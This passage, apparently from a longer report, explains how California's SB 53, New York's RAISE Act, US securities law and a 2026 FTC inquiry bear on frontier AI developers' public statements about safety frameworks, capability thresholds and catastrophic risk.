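California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess their capability thresholds. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, including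 unreleased ones.

SB 53 does not require developers to predict when they will cross a threshold, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A forecast is therefore not unlawful merely because it turns out wrong, but it might be if it ignored evidence the company already had. Auditors apply a similar test to past estimates. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

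Companies may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether a published statement fairly represented the private evidence.

The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. Private evaluators such as METR are not among the listed recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to one without the company's permission may have less protection than one who goes to the state. This is a problem if evaluators are supposed to be the ones questioning employees.

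New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it regulates what developers disclose about their safety work but does not require dated forecasts.

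**Statements to investors.** Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus dated 10 November that it had met its acceleration threshold. The law is much stricter about statements in a prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a registered offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement when it took effect or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

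Companies normally have some legal protection for predictions. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Courts can still take clear warnings into account in those cases. A company can also present a statement as only its opinion, but the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to matter. For example, if a company told investors "we believe we are below the threshold" but left out that its own central estimate was very close to it, the omission could mislead them.

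This may help explain why Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November, in an earlier version of the prospectus, that it might be about to meet the threshold. Leaving a warning out of a prospectus can be expensive, while including one that proves premature usually costs little. That would tend to push developers to disclose early, which is the opposite of the bias reviewers mostly look for in safety reports. However, the protection is for investors and covers what would matter to the value of their shares, so a risk that falls mainly on other people may not qualify.

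In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could be costly and might force changes to its models.

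An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but to show deception it generally has to establish that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affected their choices. That test easily covers an advertisement that calls a product safe, but it fits a sentence about the pace of AI research in a long technical report less well, because few customers will have read that sentence or based a decision on it. The commission can, however, compel a company to produce dated internal forecasts, drafts of its public statements and messages in which staff argued over the wording. A private reviewer can see those only if the company agrees.
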